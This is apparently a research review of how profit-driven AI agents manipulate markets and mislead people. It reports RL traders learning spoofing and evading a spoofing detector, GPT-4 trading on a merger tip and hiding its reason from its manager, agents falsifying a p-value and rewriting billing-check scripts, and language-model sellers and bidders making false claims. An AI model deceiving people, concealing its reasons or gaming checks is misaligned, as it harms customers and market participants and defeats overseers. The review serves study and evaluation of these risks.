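Penalising an agent for complaints works only when buyers realise that something is wrong. In Anderson's surveys, 43% of people who paid for an item that never arrived complained to the seller or manufacturer, but only 6% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair did, perhaps because many couldn't tell whether the repair was real. Suppose an operator takes $100 off the score for each complaint it receives. With 1,000 victims each, the agent would lose up to $43,000 for the missing deliveries and up to $6,000 for the fake repairs.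 If the two schemes were otherwise equally profitable, the agent would score higher with the repairs, which customers are less likely to recognise as fraud.

An account ban can be the most expensive signal, because the agent can no longer earn anything through that account. But platforms mostly ban accounts for breaking their own rules, such as by sending too many messages or scraping data. They may not know whether a recipient consented to a call or whether an accusation in an article is true. A ban also costs the operator less if it has spread its traffic over ten accounts.

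## Do profit-seeking trading agents discover manipulation on their own?

In simulated markets, several agents with no goal except profit have learned to manipulate prices. The experiments differ in how much of the manipulation the designers built in. In some, the agent chooses from a menu that already includes spoofing. In others, it decides only how much to buy or sell, so any harmful pattern has to come from the sequence of its trades.

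### Byrd's simulated market

Byrd built a market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred place orders at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and another 500 buy when the price is below their estimate and sell when it is above. The last ten are high-frequency traders that predict the next price move from the order book, so a false bid can directly fool only them.

His agent uses Q-learning, a form of RL that keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. It describes its situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owns shares, whether it has unfilled orders and whether the market has moved since it placed them. It can then do one of six things:

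- buy a set quantity at the current price
- sell everything it owns
- bid for more shares at slightly below the current price
- cancel its unfilled orders
- replace its old bid with one near the new price
- do nothing

The reward is the profit or loss each time the agent sells its shares, minus a small fee for every message it sends to the exchange.

None of the six actions is manipulative alone, but Byrd knew when he chose them that an agent could use them to spoof. He first wrote a fixed spoofing strategy and a fixed honest one, and checked that both made money. The fifth action performs step 4 of the spoof described earlier, where the trader moves its large bids up behind the rising price. The agent still had to learn which sequence of actions made money.

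Byrd also trained a restricted agent that could only buy, sell or do nothing. He trained each learner for ten simulated days and measured its results over the next ten. The table gives average daily results. The detector score, which comes from the neural network described earlier, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an agent's last 20 actions resemble spoofing.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Loss per high-frequency trader |
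|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing strategy | 0.842 | $48,627 | $158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Learner guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Learner guided by action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

The unconstrained learner earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one, and its detector score was close to that of the spoofing strategy Byrd wrote. Cancelling orders doesn't explain the whole difference in profit, because the restricted learner couldn't leave a bid in the order book.

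The $61,764 daily profit also comes from a single bid size, 2,500 shares, while the detector score of 0.755 is an average over six sizes. The unconstrained learner made $23,644 a day with bids of 750 shares and $120,997 with bids of 1,500. Raising the bid size from 1,500 to 2,500 shares halved its profit but increased the high-frequency traders' losses by more than a third.

Multiplying each group's average by its number of traders gives a combined loss of about $7 million a day for the ten high-frequency traders. The agent received less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders. Byrd suggests that the high-frequency traders had been exploiting the slower traders and no longer could. An investigator who looked only at the agent's profit would therefore greatly underestimate how much it had distorted the market.

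### Two ways to discourage spoofing

Byrd then used his detector to guide the learner during training. In reward shaping, the designer changes the reward that the agent learns from. Let r be the profit from a sale and Θ the detector score. The agent receives

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

If a sale makes $1,000 after an obvious spoof and Θ is 0.9, it counts as $100, while the same sale after ordinary trading counts in full. Byrd applies the formula only to profitable sales, so losses also count in full.

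Action reranking leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent picks its next action. The learner normally chooses at random, with better actions more likely. If Q is the estimated value of an action, its probability is proportional to e^Q. Under reranking, the program adds each possible action to the recent history, asks the detector to score the result, and makes the probability proportional to

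e^(Q × (1 − Θ))

For example, if cancelling has a value of 2 and waiting has a value of 1, the agent normally cancels 73% of the time. If the detector gives cancelling a score of 0.9 and waiting a score of 0, the value of cancelling falls to 0.2, and the agent cancels only 31% of the time.

This formula gives an action with a score of 1 a value of zero, which does not rule it out. If the only alternative is to wait at an expected loss, with a value of −1, the agent will choose the flagged action 73% of the time. Reranking can also make a suspicious action more likely if its value is negative, because it raises that value towards zero.

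### Did the guided agents stop manipulating?

Byrd concludes that the guided learners made good profits without learning to spoof. Their detector scores were more than 90% lower than the unconstrained learner's, and they did not suffer its rare, catastrophic losses. He thinks those losses occurred when someone filled its false bids.

The high-frequency traders still lost about $84,000 each per day against the reranked learner, compared with about $1,800 against the restricted one. The $84,000 is more than half of what they lost to the spoofing strategy Byrd wrote. The guided learner also made about 40 times as much as the fixed honest strategy.

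The experiment does not rule out an innocent explanation, because it had no honest agent that could bid below the current price, as the guided learners could. The learners may simply have bought more cheaply, while the high-frequency traders misread bids that were meant to be filled. But saving a few cents a share seems unlikely to raise daily profit from about $500 to more than $20,000.

The detector could also have missed a different kind of manipulation. It doesn't use price or quantity, because they did not improve its accuracy against Byrd's spoofer. It therefore can't distinguish a bid for 5 shares from a bid for 2,500, though the high-frequency traders respond to that difference. A learner rewarded for a low detector score could find a sequence that misleads those traders without resembling the original spoof.

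Byrd acknowledges much of this, saying that he equates spoofing with a high detector score and warning that the guidance can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises. His results show that the guided agents stopped triggering the detector and did much less damage than the unconstrained agent, but not that they stopped manipulating. Hiding the guided agents' orders from the other traders, as suggested earlier, would help settle whether they did.

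### When spoofing is already on the menu

Seven years earlier, in *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) had asked when a trader that already knew how to spoof would choose to do so. They model the market as a small grid in which each square represents a level of investment growth. The trader moves between squares by buying or selling two futures contracts. A shortage of trading partners blocks one square, but spoofing moves the blockage. From one starting point, the trader needs four moves to reach its target honestly and two if it spoofs.

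When spoofing and honest trading both cost one unit per move, spoofing was among the best choices in most squares. Raising the cost of spoofing to as much as 4.53 units made honest trading the only optimal behaviour. Making spoofing less reliable was less effective. It remained optimal in some squares even when it moved the blockage only 10% of the time.

The 4.53-unit cost deters the trader because it applies to every spoof. If a regulator punished one spoof in 300, roughly the rate estimated earlier for manipulated closing prices, the fine would have to be more than 1,000 units to add the same average cost per spoof.

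In a talk, Cartea (2020), a mathematician at Oxford, described a model in which an investor who wants to sell shares can place false bids to get a better price, which is called spoofing, but subtracts the expected fine from the gain. The larger the expected fine, the less the investor spoofs. The investor knows what spoofing is and how large the fine is likely to be, but an agent trained on profit alone has neither piece of information.

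In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues also build the spoofing into their agent. Whenever the agent enters the market, it automatically bids for 200 units, while the other traders order one unit at a time. The agent uses reinforcement learning only to choose the price at which it offers to sell a unit of its own. When a market maker kept many orders close to the share's underlying value, the agent made much less money than when those orders were sparse, and its behaviour became more like ordinary trading. A firm that tests an agent in a very liquid simulated market might therefore see little manipulation, then deploy the agent in a thinly traded share where manipulation is profitable.

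### Spoofing that emerges from ordinary quotes

A market maker's normal job includes placing and cancelling orders on both sides of the book, so it doesn't need a special action in order to spoof. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a paper from November 2023, work out when a learning market maker would find spoofing optimal. Its aim is to increase its wealth without holding too many shares, and it looks only at its holdings and the imbalance of the order book:

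imbalance = (bids − offers) / (bids + offers)

The formula includes only the shares at the best bid and best offer. With 400 shares on each side, the imbalance is zero. A new bid for 800 raises it to (1,200 − 400) / 1,600, or 0.5, which counts as buy-heavy in the model because it is above one third. If buyers then become more eager, the market maker can sell its own shares sooner.

Real traders behave differently when the order book is unbalanced. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, immediate buy orders for Apple shares arrived about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. For Tesla, the ratio was about 1.5. The model predicts that a learning market maker will spoof in every share the team examined, provided it is willing enough to hold unwanted shares for a while. A smaller gap between the best bid and offer made spoofing less attractive.

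These data don't show what a false bid would do. Good news about Apple might lead people both to place bids and to buy immediately, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. The prediction therefore depends on whether the market maker can tilt the book deliberately and whether other traders react as usual. Cartea and colleagues partly address this by showing that spoofing can remain optimal even when the false order doesn't always tilt the book.

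Their analysis applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy within the model, so it is more general than Byrd's experiment, which tested one type of learner. However, a real algorithm may never find that strategy.

The model also predicts a kind of spoof in which the market maker is happy to have its large order filled. It bids for many shares, buys them if someone accepts, and sells them quickly while the order book still looks buy-heavy. This may not meet the US definition of spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel the order.

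### Buying to push up the price

In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys shares in a way that raises the price, then sells them before the price falls back. A 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which makes many variations of a strategy, keeps the most successful and varies those again. The algorithm ran in an artificial market where some traders bought whenever the price was rising. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes the algorithm as discovering pump-and-dump through its interaction with those traders.

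Tsaknaki's team wanted to know whether deep RL, which uses neural networks to choose actions and estimate their value, could find the same strategy from limited data. Their agent trades over 21 steps and must finish with no shares. At each step, it chooses how much to buy or sell based on its holdings, the time and the price.

The opportunity comes from an assumption about how trades move prices. An order for v shares moves the market price by

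θ × v^δ

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale, where θ sets the strength of the effect. If δ were 1, an order ten times as large would move the price ten times as far. The experiment sets δ at 0.1, so the larger order moves it only about 26% further, and many small purchases raise the price far more than one large purchase of the same total size. A separate, temporary cost grows in proportion to each order.

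This can be profitable if, for example, every order moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A trader buys 100 shares twenty times, starting at $100.00 and paying about $100.10 on average. The price is now $100.20, and selling all 2,000 shares at that price would make $210. If the temporary cost is five cents a share on the large sale and a quarter of a cent a share on the small purchases, the trader keeps $105.

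The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the end. It wasn't given the formula or the values of θ and δ. A rival method used the formula but had to estimate the values from 500 simulated executions, and it lost money on average. After 500 practice runs, the agent made a statistically significant profit at two of the three volatility levels tested. An operator could therefore end up with a manipulative agent without studying how its trades move prices.

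Two details of the experiment weaken the evidence. The reward formula credits the agent with the value of the shares it buys, although buying costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this explains why the agent buys first, and that it sells first when they reverse the sign. The rules then force the agent to undo its position, so it could arrive at a profitable pattern partly by following the immediate reward, without learning that its own trades would improve the later price.

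Volatility is also a problem. The team based its highest volatility level on data for Microsoft shares, and the other two levels are only about a sixth and an eighth as high. At the highest level, the realistic one, no method made a statistically significant profit in 1,000 tests, even those that knew every value in the formula. The agent's average profit was still positive, but the results were so noisy that distinguishing it from zero would take about 6,000 round trips. An agent that trades all day could make that many, but it might have trouble learning from such a noisy reward.

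### Worse trades for a better benchmark

A manipulative agent can do badly in the market and still make money overall. A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of recent prices, that contracts use to calculate payments. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulate a trader with a contract whose value depends on a benchmark. The trader uses either simple fixed strategies or ones learned through deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the trader's gains in the market, but increased its gains from the contract by more. Under fairly natural assumptions, anyone with the opposite position in the benchmark loses.

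Suppose a firm's contract pays $50,000 for each cent the benchmark rises. Its agent loses $20,000 buying shares at inflated prices but raises the benchmark by a cent, so the firm gains $30,000 overall. If the firm scores the agent on its trading account, training will discourage this strategy. The wider score suggested earlier, the profit of the whole firm, has the drawback that it would reward the strategy.

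### Collusion without an agreement

Learning agents can also harm other traders by failing to compete. Two market-making agents that could each profitably offer a one-cent gap between their buying and selling prices might settle on two cents instead. If either narrowed the gap, it would gain customers briefly, but then the other would follow and both would earn less. Someone who buys 10,000 shares and later sells them would then pay $200 for the gap instead of $100, even though the agents never exchanged a message and nobody told them to cooperate.

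The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar among simulated speculators with private information. The agents learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition, which kept their profits high. In some markets they did this by punishing rivals that traded too much, and in others they had learned the same overly cautious habits. A ban on agreements between competitors would be hard to apply in either case.

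Agents can combine this kind of cooperation with manipulation. Cartea and colleagues put two learning market makers in the same market. If the agents had trained separately, they sometimes cooperated and sometimes got in each other's way, depending on the shares they held at the start. If they learned while trading against each other, they coordinated. Either both took advantage of each other's false orders, or one spoofed and the other benefited. A regulator might then find that one firm's agent placed deceptive orders and another firm's agent profited from them, even though the two firms had not communicated.

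### Language models as traders

The agents described so far started with no knowledge of markets and learned from thousands of trades. A language model is trained on text that describes manipulation and insider trading, so it may recognise an illegal opportunity the first time it encounters one. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and co-authors, GPT-4 managed a simulated investment portfolio under pressure to improve its results. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that management disapproved of trading on such information, but it often bought the shares anyway and then hid the real reason from its manager.

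The GPT-4 experiment is evidence about a different problem from Byrd's. GPT-4 did not learn insider trading by profiting from it during the experiment, and the tip made the illegal option easy to find. But a written rule against the trade did not reliably prevent it. Byrd's agent had no such rule to break, since nothing in its objective or observations distinguished a deceptive bid from an honest one.

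### What simulated markets leave out

Spoofing was easier in Byrd's experiment than it would be in a real market. The high-frequency traders lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and kept using the same strategy, whereas real firms would stop trading, change their programs or complain to the exchange. Messages from Byrd's agent also reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, at least 600 times faster than those of its nearest rival, which must have helped it to cancel false bids in time.

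Real agents have advantages that the simulated ones lacked. They can choose among many more order sizes and trade several related assets at once. A firm can also try thousands of versions of a strategy and deploy the most profitable one. We therefore can't estimate from these experiments what share of real trading agents would learn to manipulate.

A simulator that only replays past orders gives the agent no reason to learn to spoof, because nobody in it reacts to a false bid. A firm could run years of such tests without seeing any manipulation. If the agent then keeps learning while it trades with real people, it may discover that they respond to its orders.

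## Do language-model agents mislead people when it raises their results?

In experiments, language models often make false claims when this helps them sell a product, win a contract or meet a target, even if they are told to be truthful. How often they do this varies widely with the model and the wording of the task. Training a model on sales or engagement can make false claims more frequent, though less reliably than one would expect from the best-known figures.

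### Learning from simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social-media posts from news articles.

The audience was simulated too. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 characters described in short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one. The characters saw only the messages, so a customer could not check a pitch against the product description.

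El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two pitches for the same product, with some reasoning before each. The audience votes, the program discards the losing pitch, and training makes the winning pitch and its reasoning more likely. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each character wrote about the pitches. It minimises

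(error on the winning pitch) + λ × (error on the audience's comments)

where λ is a weight, set to 1. Suppose several customers write that they like to know what a watch strap is made of. A bare vote would not tell the model this, but the comments would. Neither method has a term for accuracy.

After training, each model wrote messages for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked them. It checked sales pitches with a question that followed the wording of American law on unfair and deceptive practices. It checked campaign statements and posts only for figures that were not in the source, so an invented quotation would pass.

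The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with excess win rates in brackets. A trained model that wins 56% of the audience's choices against its untrained version has an excess win rate of 6 percentage points.

| Message | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.1) | 1.27% (+0.5) |
| Sales pitch | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.3) | 2.60% (+5.9) |
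| Campaign statement | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.4) | 7.23% (+3.0) |
| Campaign statement | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.2) | 6.41% (+4.9) |
| Social-media post | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.4) | 4.79% (+7.5) |
| Social-media post | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.8) | 5.53% (+2.4) |

The clearest increase is in Qwen's posts, where the number containing invented figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49 with text feedback. All three runs of the check gave similar results. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. But Llama's posts became more popular while their invented figures became rarer, so a model can gain engagement without inventing more figures.

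The evidence on sales is much weaker. Llama's rate with text feedback rose by a relative 14%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and the trained and untrained versions had the same rate, 2.54%, in two of those runs, so the whole increase comes from the other run.

El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 sales pitches with human judgments, and the two matched on 18. Twenty pitches are too few to rule out that GPT-4o wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches. That error rate would produce about ten false flags in 1,024 pitches, which is more than the increase.

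In one clear example, a model trained with text feedback advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not say what it was made of. A factual claim like this can break consumer law, whatever the overall rate of such claims.

### The headline figures

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The "increase in sales" is an excess win rate. Every simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so the trained model could take sales from its rival but not increase the total.

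The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes after text feedback with Qwen's increase in disinformation after rejection fine-tuning. This slightly understates the problem, since Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, compared with the 22.3% in the abstract. The social-media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback.

The flagged messages also can't account for most of the gains. If every flagged Llama pitch had won all its comparisons, its win rate would have been 50 percentage points above an even contest. But flagged pitches made up only 2.6% of the total, so they would have added 1.3 points to the overall win rate, which actually rose by 5.9 points. By the same calculation, flagged posts account for at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points Qwen's posts gained.

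The rest of the improvement must come from messages that GPT-4o did not flag. Some of these may still exaggerate. For example, a trained model praised a product's "high-quality materials" without any basis in the description. But a firm that replaced every flagged message with an ordinary one would have kept most of the benefit. On these figures, the false claims look largely like a by-product of the training, and an operator that checked for them could remove many of them without losing much of the improvement.

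### Real customers and different simulated ones

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. They showed 38 paid participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback. They asked which pitch would make the participants more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it achieved with simulated customers.

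The preference is probably real, though the significance test treats all 925 answers as independent when each person gave about 24 of them. The preference does not show that false claims attracted people, because if 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, we would expect only about one among the 49. Real buyers can also look up a product or return it, which the experiment did not measure.

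In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o mini received each simulated person's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, but no biography. The trained models again won more often, but their false claims increased less consistently. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, while invented figures in campaign statements neither rose nor fell on average. Qwen's posts contained 77% more invented figures after text feedback but 12% fewer after rejection fine-tuning.

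The prompts told the sales agent to stay true to the product description and the social-media agent to stay faithful to the facts. False claims still became more common in most cases, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded any pitch that won. But El and Zou did not run a comparison without these instructions, so the instructions may have prevented many other false claims.

El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. The service rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

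### Bidding agents that rewrite their own instructions

An operator can optimise an agent without retraining its model. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues let agents revise their own written instructions after competing for a contract. Each of the 50 scenarios had two bidders and a client. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timetable. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o also played an auditor that could read the private profiles and count false claims.

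After a session, the agent reviewed what both bidders had said, worked out what might have succeeded and changed its instructions accordingly. The table compares its results before and after one revision, with a prompt that did not mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
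| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3 Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

Ying and colleagues describe deception as emerging spontaneously from this process, but the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before they had revised anything. The revision made deception denser and the bids much more successful. One revision can't establish Ying and colleagues' further claim that deception is "evolutionarily stable", which would mean that it persists over many rounds against other strategies.

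Explicit permission to deceive made little difference to some agents. After the revision, GPT-5 won 46% of contracts with permission and 48% without it. In a separate test, two rival agents could question each other's claims over several turns, but 80% to 92% of sessions contained a false claim even when the prompt did not mention deception.

It's unclear how many of the extra contracts came from lying, because an agent that reviews a lost bid can also learn to answer the client's question more directly. To separate these effects, Ying and colleagues told some agents to favour honest strategies when revising their instructions. Under this condition, Gemini won every contract.

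Under this guidance, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 when they revised their instructions freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra persuasive effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of distinct deceptive claims. The agents seem to have put more false claims into fewer turns, so this was not a test of honest bidding.

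The deceptive strategies also transferred better to new contracts. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with instructions developed for deception, while Qwen won 67% with instructions developed for honesty. The test covered only nine new scenarios, so this result is suggestive at best.

The simulation ends when the client chooses a bidder. If an agent promised to build a website in six weeks and its firm needed twelve, a real client would probably complain, refuse to pay in full or warn others. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture long-term reputation.

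### A stated target and an ordered result

The next experiments involve no learning. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents a job on a simulated computer, with files, scripts and a performance target. They also gave the agents rules, such as reporting data honestly, that conflicted with the easiest way to reach the target. The May 2026 version has 40 such scenarios and tests 12 models.

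Each scenario comes with two prompts. In a scenario about a journal submission, the milder prompt says that a "PASS" from a checking script indicates a good chance of acceptance. The stronger prompt says "we must ensure" that the result is statistically significant and that the script returns a pass. Neither prompt tells the agent to falsify anything.

Under the stronger prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ran the correct analysis and got a p-value of 0.018. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong. The journal required a value below 0.01, and the agent replaced 0.018 with 0.0045 in the results file.

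Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5 for misconduct, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation. Models did not score their own runs. Overall violation rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The table shows how the wording affected six of the 12 models.

| Model | Target stated | Result ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% |
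| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Most violations did not require an order. Across all models, agents broke a rule in 159 cases when the prompt ordered the agent to achieve the result. In 109 of those cases, the same model also broke a rule when the prompt only stated the target. Another 30 violations happened only with the milder prompt.

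Li and colleagues suggest that an order can make the conflict obvious enough to trigger a refusal. In a medical billing scenario, Gemini refused to exaggerate patients' treatment when the prompt ordered it to achieve a financial result. When the prompt only described financial pressure, Gemini rewrote the scripts that assigned and checked billing codes so that more treatments qualified for higher payments.

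The two prompts don't always differ sharply. In one hospital scenario, the leadership "requires" a safety score of at least 98 in the milder prompt, while the wording in the stronger one is "we must ensure" it. An employee would probably hear both as orders. The comparison shows that agents cheat without a direct command, but it is therefore weaker evidence about how they behave under a gentle incentive.

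Seemingly minor changes in context mattered more. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when doing similar statistical work for a grant renewal. An operator that tested its agent on grant applications could badly underestimate how often it would break the rules when preparing journal articles.

Nearly half of the 40 scenarios are medical, while only four concern finance and four concern social media. In scenarios closer to commercial trading and publishing, agents broke rules in 16 of 24 runs of a marketing campaign, 20 of 24 runs of a scenario called "Propaganda-Engine", and none of 23 runs involving an automated investment adviser. These results vary too much for an average over a few scenarios to be informative.

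Li and colleagues reject using their rates to estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. They chose scenarios in which a target conflicts with a rule, and most ordinary tasks don't involve such a conflict. No humans checked the scores, although in 96.5% of runs at least three of the four judging models agreed on whether there was a violation. Claude's count of zero in 80 runs doesn't prove that its true rate is zero.

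The benchmark is better suited to comparing models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 broke rules in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. Gemini's rate fell from 55.6% to 43.8% between two versions, though this could be due to chance. A firm that switches its agent to a newer model may therefore get better results and more violations from the same prompt.

Li and colleagues showed each model a record of its actions and asked it to judge them. Of the 11 models with any violations, seven judged at least 82% of their own violations to be unethical. The ability to identify misconduct evidently did not prevent it. An operator could still use this ability by having the model review the agent's work before anyone relies on it.

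### When the facts stay the same and the prompt changes

The largest of these comparisons, *DECEPEVAL* (2026), by Xu, Yu and colleagues, appeared in October 2026 and tests newer models. It contains 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional fields. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, tools and required output, but one prompt adds a reason to deceive. Xu and colleagues sort these reasons into four kinds:

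- pressure, such as the threat of replacement after a missed deadline
- an incentive, such as a reward for the highest-ranked result
- an opportunity, such as a reviewer who cannot check the evidence
- a conflict between being truthful and another goal

In the three groups of tasks, agents report on work they did with software tools, write code that has to pass tests, or carry out long jobs in which the facts change along the way. Claude Fable 5 judged whether each agent had misrepresented what it knew. On a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts matched the combined judgments of human reviewers 97% of the time.

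| Task | Average deception rate, neutral prompt | Average rate with a reason to deceive | Range across nine models with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on tool use | 9.8% | 51.3% | 27.1% to 80.6% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% | 10.7% to 68.1% |
| Long jobs | 31.3% | 87.0% | 47.8% to 99.6% |

Some models that rarely deceived under the neutral prompt did so often when the prompt gave a reason. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of long jobs under the neutral prompt and in 99.6% under the other. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 1.5% to 47.8%, which was still the lowest rate in that group.

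In the tool-use tasks, incentives had the strongest effect on deception for eight of the nine models, and pressure usually had the weakest. This matters for agents that work towards sales or engagement, because their operators mostly offer them something to gain. When the prompt gave a reason to deceive, tasks in finance and organisational management had one of the highest rates of deception, at 72.7% of runs. Software engineering had the lowest, at 37.2%, possibly because tests can expose a false claim that code works.

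But some of the added text is close to a request for a false report. In one task, an agent must download an aircraft's inspection record, and the download fails. The neutral prompt is a request for the status of the evidence. The other prompt also includes the instruction "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." There is no location to return, so an agent that invents one deceives its user, but it also follows the instruction as literally as it can. The result is therefore evidence about obedience as well as the effect of weak checking.

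Giving a model more reasons to deceive does not always make it deceive more. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one at a time. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four conditions, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Perhaps the combined prompts looked more like an attempt to make the model misbehave. The experiment used one model and always added the conditions in the same order, but its result is consistent with the billing scenario, where Gemini behaved better under the more forceful prompt.

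If the pattern holds more widely, an agent may make more false claims when a sales manager writes "we're close to our monthly target" than when the manager writes a page of warnings about the consequences of failure. A test full of threats and bribes could therefore make an agent look safer than it would be in ordinary commercial use.

Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' tests, while Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.3% of Xu and colleagues' long jobs, even under neutral prompts. The tasks, models and judges all differ, so we can't conclude that Opus 5 is less honest than Opus 4.7. Operators shouldn't take a good result on either benchmark as proof that a model is honest in general.

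### Does training create the behaviour or does pressure reveal it?

Unlike Byrd's trading agent, a language model can write a persuasive false claim before an operator gives it a sales target. The experiments separate the effects of training from those of pressure by holding different things constant.

El and Zou kept the prompts the same and changed the models through training. The untrained models already made some false claims. Training made these considerably more frequent in Qwen's posts but less frequent in Llama's. Whether training for success raises or lowers the rate of false claims seems to depend on what else makes a message popular with the audience.

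Xu and colleagues kept the models the same and changed the prompts. This produced much larger increases, without any training on the task. Pressure and incentives can evidently bring out deception that a neutral test would miss. Li and colleagues' results suggest the same, but both of their versions put the agent under some pressure, so they had no neutral prompt for comparison.

Ying and colleagues' agents combine the two. The models stayed the same, but each agent rewrote its own instructions after seeing which bid had won. Deception was high from the start, and optimisation increased it.

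Pressure to sell can reveal a tendency to mislead that the model already has, and optimisation can change that tendency. These effects call for different precautions. An operator can look for an existing tendency before deployment by testing the agent with realistic sales targets and checking its claims. But if optimisation changes the tendency, the test goes out of date whenever the agent learns or someone rewrites its prompt. Suppose a shop tests its agent in January and finds one false claim in 200 emails. By June, the shop has replaced the agent's prompt 12 times, always with the version that sold most, so the January result may no longer describe the emails the agent is sending.

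None of these experiments shows how often the behaviour occurs in real businesses. Simulated clients don't ask for refunds, and the benchmark designers chose tasks in which honesty would hurt the agent's results. But the behaviour has appeared in models from many companies and on several kinds of task, so an operator would need evidence about its own agent before assuming it is an exception.

### Training a model to mislead less

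Training can also reduce deception if the objective measures it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, studied conversations between a model that knows some facts and a trusting listener. In one of their four tasks, a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a small house with no garage might call it spacious.

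Counting false sentences would catch that claim but could miss subtler ones. The seller could truthfully say, "You'll never struggle to park here", because the street has plenty of spaces, but the buyer may conclude that the house has a garage. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore measure how far the listener's resulting beliefs are from the truth, which they call belief misalignment.

A simplified version of the measure adds up the gaps between the buyer's belief and the truth for each feature of the house. If the buyer is 90% sure that the house is large and 80% sure that it has a garage, and both are false, the total is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. An honest conversation would bring the total close to zero. Another language model estimates the buyer's beliefs after each turn. The measure matched people's judgments of deception better than the existing measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tested. It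 also resembles the test for misleading claims in consumer law.

Across eight models, about 26% of turns were deceptive, even though the prompts gave the models seemingly harmless goals. The average was 43% for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to guide training. Companies use this method partly to make models safer, but it did not reliably make these models honest when they were selling something.

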